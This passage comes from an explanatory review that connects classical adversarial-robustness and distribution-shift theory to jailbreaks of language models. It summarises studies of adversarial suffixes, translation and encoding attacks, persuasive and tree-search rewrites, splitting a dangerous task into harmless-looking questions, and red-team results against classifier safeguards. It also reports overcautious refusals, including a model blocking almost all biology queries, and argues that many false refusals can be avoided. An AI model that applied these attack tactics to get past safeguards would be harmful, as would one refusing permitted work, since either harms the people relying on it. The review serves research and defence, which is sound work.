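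They also trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when ten classes shared two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when the layer had ten dimensions (0.16). The narrowest layer also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so it isn't typical of useful classifiers. Widening the layer removed most of the side effects, but Shi and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness stayed low at every width. This suggests that these image classifiers have other weaknesses at least as important as the overlaps.

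### Superposition in language models

Language models could have this problem. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096 dimensions, or over 31 tokens per dimension. But the evidence Shi and colleagues review on attacks comes from toy models and image networks, and they consider how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally an open question. They describe no experiment showing that superposition causes jailbreaks.

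Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied why fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave more widely. They propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they removed the half of a mixed training set whose features lay closest to toxic ones. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random. The experiment changed the training data rather than the overlap itself, and it didn't involve an attacker's prompt.

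A direct test would reduce the overlap between features without changing the model's size or its performance on ordinary tasks, then measure attack success. Shi and colleagues treat this as an open problem even for networks in general. Superposition is a plausible cause of jailbreaks, but the argument for it currently rests on an analogy with much simpler networks.

### Real but fragile features

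Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They suggested that attacks exploit patterns in the data that predict the right label but that a small change can reverse, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. People may be unable to see such patterns in real images.

In the main experiment, which Gorton and Lewis also discuss, researchers trained a new network on images whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they slightly changed a picture of a dog so that an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled the altered picture "cat". After training on many such examples, the new network classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the slight changes must have contained real information about cats.

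Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that this account also attributes transfer to fragile features that different models share. Like Tsipras and colleagues' explanation, this account predicts that models trained on similar data share the most attacks.

Superposition can also explain the same observations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images activate interfering combinations of useful features, from which the new network can learn. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how a network stores a feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another.

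Their artificial task helps to distinguish the two accounts. They trained networks on the same data from different random starting points and measured how often attacks transferred. Only 5% of attacks transferred when features appeared independently of one another. The rate was 33% when features appeared in pairs and 98% when correlations across all the features forced every network to arrange them in nearly the same way. The networks in each comparison had learned from the same kind of data, so similar data wasn't enough for transfer. Transfer depended on whether the data led the networks to arrange their features alike. Differences in arrangement would also help explain why attacks transferred poorly between Anwar and colleagues' larger transformers, but not why they transferred well between the smaller ones.

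### Transfer between language models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for the corresponding pattern in 20 open language models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average score for harmful and helpful answers. They counted it as successful on another model if any of the ten answers scored at least half the maximum.

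The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, every prompt is paired with the 100 others whose activations are most similar to its own. The similarity is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. Because the prompts are all harmless, the measure doesn't directly compare how the models refuse.

Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to succeed on another, and strength predicted success better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that group had only 15 pairs from six models, three of which were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models from the same family also tend to share training data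 and safety training, and either could produce the same correlation.

Angell and colleagues therefore also changed the similarity themselves, by giving three models additional training that brought each closer to a model from another family. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by about 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Transfer to the other model increased in all three pairs, both for existing jailbreaks and for new ones built against the retrained model.

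Compared with the correlation, this is much better evidence that making models more alike makes them share more weaknesses. It doesn't show that the activations are the cause, because the additional training also changed how the models answered. Similarity levelled off early in that training, and the increase in transfer didn't follow it exactly. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the representations and not just gaps in safety training, but models that represent text similarly may also have similar gaps.

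### How suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues connected transfer to the refusal direction. For each of four open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, they built 100 adversarial suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on requests it was not built for. A suffix was more likely to work if it moved the activations further from the refusal direction. When this shift was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 4 to 35 times as high, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

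When they analysed several factors together, the push remained the strongest predictor on three models. On the fourth, Vicuna, the push mattered less than how strongly the request activated the refusal direction before the suffix was added. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two.

The measurements show that an attacker's text shifts the model's internal refusal score, as the linear account requires. However, the shift and the outcome it predicts were measured on the same model with the same request and suffix. A suffix that gets a model to comply would probably lower its refusal score, so the correlation provides little evidence about why that suffix works or whether the effects of its tokens add up linearly.

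Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. An explanation also has to include the strength of the attack and the resistance of the target.

The interventions had small effects. Rewording requests so that they activated the refusal direction more strongly made suffixes slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. On Llama 3.2, Ball and colleagues also tried six settings of an intervention meant to increase the push. Success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell to 0.9% at the worst. The refusal direction is a good indicator of whether a suffix has worked, but so far researchers have been able to use it only slightly to control whether the suffix will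 work elsewhere.

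## Comparisons across many models under distribution shift

In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared many models and found a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. The fit can be very close.

### The straight-line relation

For 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the dataset. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on images from later years, a straight line explained 98.4%. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more of the same data, moved it along the same line.

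Earlier theory had only set a limit on the gap between the two accuracies, given some measure of the distance between the two datasets. Almost any pattern within that limit would have been compatible with the theory.

The line is straightest when both axes show the *probit* of the accuracy. This is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. The probit is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.96 for 97.5%.

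### Deriving the line from a Gaussian model

In the model that Miller and colleagues proposed, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is

x = yμ + noise

where μ is the average of the positive class and the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature. A linear classifier with weights θ computes the score θ·x. For the positive class, this score averages θ·μ and has a standard deviation of σ‖θ‖. The classifier is right whenever the score is positive, so

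probit of old accuracy = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift multiplies the class average by α and the noise by γ. It also moves the average by a distance β in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of old accuracy + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

With d features, a random direction usually overlaps with any fixed set of weights by only about 1/√d, so the last term is close to zero when d is large. Every linear classifier therefore lies close to a straight line with slope α/γ, regardless of how it was trained.

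If the slope is 0.8, a classifier with 90% accuracy (a probit of 1.28) falls to about 85% (1.03) under the shift, and one with 97.5% accuracy (1.96) falls to about 94% (1.57). The better classifier loses fewer percentage points, but its error rate more than doubles, while the weaker one's rises by about half.

The theory gives the form of the curve, but α and γ have to be measured on each new dataset. It also requires the spread of the data to keep its shape, growing or shrinking by the same factor in every direction, and Miller and colleagues tested this condition. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 photographs, which vary much more in some directions than in others, a line explained only 44% of the variation. With noise that had the same shape as the data, it explained 93%. Although the Gaussian model was an after-the-fact explanation, these results matched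 a prediction derived from it.

### When the line breaks or reverses

On one medical dataset, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. The task was to detect tumours in tissue images, and the shift was to a hospital whose images were not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had between 50% and 95% accuracy on images from the new one.

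Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked at the same data more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. (ID, or in-distribution, data is familiar, and OOD, or out-of-distribution, data is shifted.) They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks many times, for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only one training length, which is roughly how earlier studies had sampled models. They also found reversals, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

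A small change to the Gaussian model can reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data. Suppose a classifier can use one core feature and one spurious feature, each averaging 1 in the direction of the right class with noise of standard deviation 1. In the new data, the spurious feature points toward the wrong class. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature is 84% accurate on both datasets. Giving it half the weight of the core feature raises accuracy on familiar data to 91% but lowers it to 67% on new data, and equal weights give 92% and 50%. The derivation of the line fails here because the shift no longer multiplies every component of the class average by the same number.

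Label noise can also reverse the positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which region was a misleading cue, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among classifiers that fitted the corrupted labels exactly, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on shifted data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training stopped before an exact fit.

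As in overparameterized regression, memorizing wrong labels puts weight on many irrelevant features, which does little damage until a shift moves them together. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the error on shifted data is at least 1 − e^(−Γ) in this case, where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. The bound requires the shift to push against the classifier's weights on average, and the classifier's scores to be small enough for that push to overturn them. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data improved accuracy on unshifted data and reduced it on shifted data.

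Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice, partly because the usual tests may not reveal it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that a positive line can come from pooling different kinds of examples. They searched widely used test sets for coherent subsets and found some where the line does not hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the benchmarks that show the line leave out harmful changes in spurious cues. A good straight-line fit may therefore reflect the researchers' choice of shifts as much as the models themselves.

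### Benchmark scores of language models

In an encouraging early result, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models pretrained on different collections of text fell on a single line after fine-tuning for question answering. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the related question of how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. They found that the pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, training settings and even quite different architectures had limited effect. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that more of the same training moves a model along a line, while different data can put it on a different one.

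The line's slope can differ greatly between shifts. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same kind of task. One model with 30 billion parameters was 96.1% accurate on familiar data, 86.0% on one of the seven and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. In the Gaussian model, these results correspond to slopes of about 0.61 and zero.

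Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted dataset tends to do so on others. They followed each model through fine-tuning, removed the part of its accuracy on shifted data that its accuracy on familiar data could predict, and correlated the remainders between datasets. Some pairs of datasets were strongly positively correlated and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models, so results on one shifted test set are a poor guide to results on another. Under the Gaussian model, the remainders would be uncorrelated because each shift has its own random direction. This fits the lack of an overall trend but doesn't explain the strong correlations in individual pairs.

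Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) found that performance on the original task was generally a good indicator of performance under several kinds of shift, but the correlation was negative for some large shifts. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on three benchmarks reworded without changing their meaning. The rewording changed the models' rankings. Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on one benchmark and less on the other two.

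*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across valid phrasings of the same problems averages 74.7 percentage points over eight models and three benchmarks. This gap shows how much someone could change accuracy by choosing the phrasing, but it is a weaker guide to the loss from a typical rewording.

For current models, the accuracy on the horizontal axis may be unreliable. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. On the probit scale, both drops correspond to a slope of about 0.46, so the slope from the first model predicts 67.3% for the second. Two models are too few to establish a line, and with only two attempts per modified task, the close match is partly luck. But the drops are large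 for small changes to familiar tasks, which suggests the models had adapted to the originals.

The same study found that some base models had memorized test questions and their answers. It recalculated the scores of four such models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. Its unaided score therefore lies somewhere between the two figures. Memorized answers raise a model's score on the familiar test but don't improve it on new questions, so a contaminated model will fall below a line fitted to clean ones.

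Developers can sometimes check without labelled data whether a model's accuracy on familiar inputs is a good guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when image classifiers' accuracies on the two kinds of input have a strong linear relationship, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other follow nearly the same line, and that when the relationship is weak for accuracy, it is also weak for agreement. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can do it on new inputs before relying on old scores.

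### Fine-tuning and distorted features

The line can also fail to hold between two ways of training the same model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, with full fine-tuning, which changes all the layers. Its analysis of a two-layer linear network predicted that fine-tuning would do better on familiar data but worse under large shifts if the pretrained features were good.

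A small example shows the cause. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining produced one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by a number v that starts at zero. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns v = 2, which is correct for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning adjusts v and the feature together, but it can't change the feature's weight on x₂ because x₂ is zero in every training example. With very small steps, it ends at v = 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂, so the output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. If the developer starts with linear probing, v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to correct and the feature doesn't change.

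Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the distortion harms accuracy on shifted data throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't prevent the harm. They then test the predictions on image classifiers under ten distribution shifts.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
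| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing under only two of the shifts. Both were to datasets that closely imitated the original, as the theory implies. Even when the researchers chose the best stopping point using the shifted data, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning also changed the features of images from the original distribution more than those of shifted images. These results are unusually good support for a linear theory, because the theory predicted the direction of the effect, its mechanism and a remedy that worked.

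The theory is less certain to apply to chatbots. In the proof, the distortion depends on how far the last layer starts from its ideal value, and an untrained last layer starts far away. Fine-tuned language models usually keep the output layer from pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues kept it in their experiments, and they note that results from such fine-tuning aren't directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

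### Overtrained models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, also use a two-layer linear network, but to study the effect of longer pretraining. Their network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. After pretraining the network, they disturb its weights, either by adding random noise or by fine-tuning it on another task.

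With noise of standard deviation s in each weight and d input dimensions, learning one more feature of strength a changes the loss after the disturbance by at least

(2ds² − a) × a

The new feature removes an error of a², but the weights that carry it also amplify the noise, which adds 2ds²a. With d = 100 and s = 0.05, 2ds² is 0.5, so any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the disturbed network worse, although it improves the undisturbed one. Since the network learns the strongest features first, further pretraining does only harm after a certain point, which comes sooner with more noise. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Penalizing large changes to the weights delays the harm, but the network then learns the new task less well.

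In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Because the checkpoints came from a single training run, they also differed in their learning rates. The researchers therefore pretrained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, in a way that removed this difference. Longer pretraining again made the models more sensitive, both to noise and to fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each new task, the harm appeared on only some tasks.

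The linear theory therefore predicted that the failure exists and that larger disturbances make it start sooner. It doesn't predict how many tokens are too many for a real model. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens. If the harm depends on the number of tokens per parameter, which the theory doesn't establish, it might begin at roughly 17 trillion tokens for these models. The experiments measured general abilities, so they don't show whether longer pretraining makes refusals easier to remove.

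### Jailbreaks as a mismatch in coverage

Refusing is also a skill that a model learns on some inputs and has to apply to others. As *Jailbroken* argued in 2023, a model may understand an unfamiliar kind of request without having learned to refuse it.

The straight-line relation can illustrate this if each skill has its own slope. Suppose a model understands 97.5% of plain requests and refuses 99% of harmful ones. If a new format has a slope of 0.8 for understanding and 0.3 for refusal, the model still understands 94% of requests but refuses only 76% of harmful ones. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gives harmful answers to about 23% of harmful requests. These slopes are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such slopes for refusal.

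The account predicts that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak, and *Jailbroken* found an example. When the researchers encoded 32 harmful requests in a different text format, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, because it usually couldn't understand the encoded text. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because its developer had trained it against them, but an attack that combined several other methods succeeded on 84% of the requests. *Jailbroken* concluded that larger models and more data alone wouldn't fix these vulnerabilities, because new abilities keep adding kinds of input that safety training has to cover.

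Translation alone has become a much weaker attack on newer models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested models in ten languages. When given plain harmful requests, GPT-4o produced unsafe answers 3% to 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 1.5% to 6% of the time. GPT-4o's rate in Telugu was 4%, the same as in English. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which tested models including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, also found translated single requests mostly ineffective. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 52.7% to 83.6% of the time in English, the language that safety training covers best.

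Language mattered more when prompts included a jailbreak. One method raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate to between 44% and 65% in every language, including 61% in English. With another, the rates were 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. A simple ranking of languages by amount of training text doesn't explain these results, since the second method succeeded about as often in Telugu (38.5%) as in Chinese (32.5%), which has more training text.

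Larger models aren't reliably less vulnerable either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports attack success rates from 0.5% to 17.0% for seven open models on 103 requests involving harm and misuse. A model with 70 billion parameters had the highest rate, and a model from the same family with 8 billion had 13.4%. Differences in safety training probably explain much of the range.

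The mismatch account has held up best as advice. It implies that broader safety training should help, and attacks that rely on plain translation did become much less effective. As a theory, it is still too flexible, because it can attribute any successful attack to a gap in safety training. If a multi-turn conversation in English jailbreaks a model, for example, one can say that safety training included too few long conversations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the account more precise by mapping the domains that a model's training covers. To test the account properly, researchers would have to measure how well an open safety dataset covers each format, predict the attack success rates, and only then run the attacks.

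### An adversary who chooses the shift

The derivation of the straight line assumes that the shift does not depend on the models being tested. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction Δ.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, the slope is 0.8 and β/(γσ) is 1. A random Δ typically changes the probit of the new accuracy by about 0.01. An adversary who points Δ against a classifier's weights can lower the probit by 1. This effect is √d = 100 times larger, as in the linear account of adversarial examples. A classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data then falls to 51% instead of 85%. Another classifier with the same accuracy on familiar data, but with weights nearly perpendicular to the first one's, would stay close to 85% under the same shift, so accuracy on familiar data no longer predicts accuracy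 after the shift.

Averages over many shifts can hide this risk. In the tests on GPT-4o, the method that did best in Bengali had an average success rate of 28% across the ten languages. An attacker who can choose the language has a success rate of at least 82%.

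## Red-teaming and deployed systems

Red-teamers who test a deployed model write their own prompts, read the replies and try again, so they aren't limited to a distribution shift that someone else chose. The attackers in the classical proofs also choose their inputs, but they have different powers.

| | Attacker in the classical proofs | Attacker of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| May change | Each input feature, by a small amount | The whole text, often over several turns |
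| Knows | The distribution of the data, or the model itself | Usually only the model's replies |
| Can spend | Enough to find the worst allowed change | A limited number of tries |
| Succeeds with | A wrong label on one input | An answer that a judge considers harmful |
| Faces | One classifier | A model, often with filters and monitoring around it |

The attacker in the proofs always finds the most damaging small change. Real attackers may miss that change or make larger ones, so the robust accuracy in a proof is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well a model will withstand real attacks.

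### Why the newer problem is harder

The small-perturbation problem was still largely unsolved in 2025, but it has an exact goal, a fixed limit on changes to the input, and a score that anyone can compute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has lost all three.

The gradient-based searches that supply strong attacks for adversarial training on images work poorly on text. Even a crude proxy goal, such as getting the model to begin with a phrase of agreement, was hard to optimize, and in early 2025 people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Evaluation also has new pitfalls. A defence that filters answers with the same judge that later scores it will get a perfect score, no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses.

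Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier has to assign every label to some images. They reply that an attacker can break a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an outside firm spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce known software exploits. The firm never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. The classical theory does not cover this kind of attack, because it counts a failure only when the model gives the wrong output for some input, and here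 every answer could be right by the developer's rules and still help the attacker.

### The 2026 red-team study

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first posted in June 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 against attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A later version added Fable 5.1. An openly available language model that no longer refused harmful requests wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks, with access only to the targets' replies. One model flagged apparent successes during the attack. Five other models, each from a different developer, then reviewed them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four agreed.

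| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which tries several rewrites and pursues the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to refusals (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | no data |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | no data |

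The first two types, which adapt to the model's replies, produced 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. Fixed disguises hardly worked. Their success rates count each of six disguises as a separate attempt, but even if every success came from a different request, the disguises would have broken only 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In 2023, however, encoding was still an effective attack on GPT-4.

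This agrees with the early finding that optimized changes reduce the accuracy of image classifiers far more than random ones do. A fixed disguise is like a distribution shift that the developer can anticipate and train on, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for a shift that the training missed.

The details of the attacks fit the classical picture less well. In the linear account, an attack combines many tiny changes that are individually harmless. The successful attacks on these models usually made one large change, presenting the request as something a researcher or novelist might need. They also needed little search. On the two Fable models, tree search found a little over half of its successful attacks at the first of three steps, and on Fable 5.1 a single persuasive rewrite worked nearly as well as the whole search.

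Robustness didn't improve steadily from one version to the next. On the two types of attack that all three models faced, the combined success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Part of this difference reflects how often the models replied. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of the attempts, and an empty response can't count as a successful attack. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rates for tree search were much closer, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%, while those for persuasion stayed far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. These comparisons aren't exactly like for like, because each model replied to a different set of prompts.

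Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which might explain some of its higher rates. But in Anthropic's own tests, the model underlying Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The decline is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### The relative capability of attacker and target

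The classical proofs leave out the attacker's skill. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how much this skill matters when one language model attacks another. They tested more than 500 pairs of models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse.

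As a measure of capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, their law is

logit(attack success rate) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The median values across targets were k = 1.5 and b = −0.7. When attacker and target are equally capable, the law gives a success rate of 33%. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds against 68% of requests on a target that scores 60%. If they swap roles, the rate falls to 10%.

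Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 family, and it closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models that they had left out of the fit. Few of the classical theories have produced a successful numerical forecast like this. The law failed for three early Llama models, which the researchers excluded from the general trend. These models resisted much more capable attackers, presumably because of heavy safety training.

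The law implies that a deployed model can become less safe without changing, because better attacking models become available. It also predicts that people will have less success attacking models as the models become more capable than they are. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the test, for which the law predicts a success rate of about 14% against a model that scores 95%. That forecast assumes that people use tactics like those in the experiments and get no help from a stronger model.

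Franco's results show that the capability gap can't be the whole explanation. k was almost the same for the two attacks that Panfilov and colleagues compared, so a more capable attacker should multiply the odds of success by a similar factor with either. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the odds rose about 20-fold for persuasion but only 1.8-fold for tree search. A stronger attacking model could account for one of these changes but not both. It seems more likely that Fable 5.1's training changed how it responds to persuasion.

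### Refusals of harmless requests

If robustness conflicts with accuracy, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, safer models should refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models, many of them small or several years old, refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones unsafely. On a set of borderline requests, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless ones. Across the models, this refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. The rates for Airavata, an Indian model of similar size, were 40.70% and 11.70%.

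These results don't refute the theory, which describes a limit on how accurate and robust a model can be at once. Most models fall short of that limit, so one can beat another on both measures. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The study also used fixed test prompts rather than attacks that adapt to the model, so it measured ordinary safety more than robustness.

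The results suggest that many refusals of harmless requests are avoidable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this with an experiment that divides the refusals in safety-training data into the statement that refuses and the explanation of why. Models trained only on the explanations made fewer false refusals, and they were rarely less safe. Some false refusals that seem to be an unavoidable result of safety training therefore come from the way developers write training examples.

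### The cost of separate safeguards

Developers also place classifiers around a model to block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's first published version of such a system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both the computation and the refusals. In their system, a linear probe reads activations that the model has already computed, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. It refused 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% as much computation as their rebuilt version of the older design.

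The new design did not seem less robust. Red-teamers looked for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in 198,000 against the new one. The new system may well be better, but if it were as vulnerable as the old one, testers would still have found at most one such jailbreak in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. In more than 1,700 hours, no red-teamer in the main program found an attack that answered all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the program did find such attacks on an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

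A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards but also make its answers less accurate, an effect that the classical robustness models don't include. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks that had worked on the older design and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

This gives some support to the view that preventing one narrow kind of harm in every context is easier than making a model robust in general. But a narrow ban still hinders people who work close to its boundary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, because Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. An update in August reduced these diversions by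 about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

An average across many tasks can hide how much safeguards lower a model's performance in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on one test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testing triggered its safeguards. On a broad test of work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those that the safeguards diverted to a weaker model. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, sometimes on harmless requests.

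Similarly, in cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Its classifiers made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. The underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics outside the specially protected areas, and Anthropic had reported the same for Fable 5 in June.

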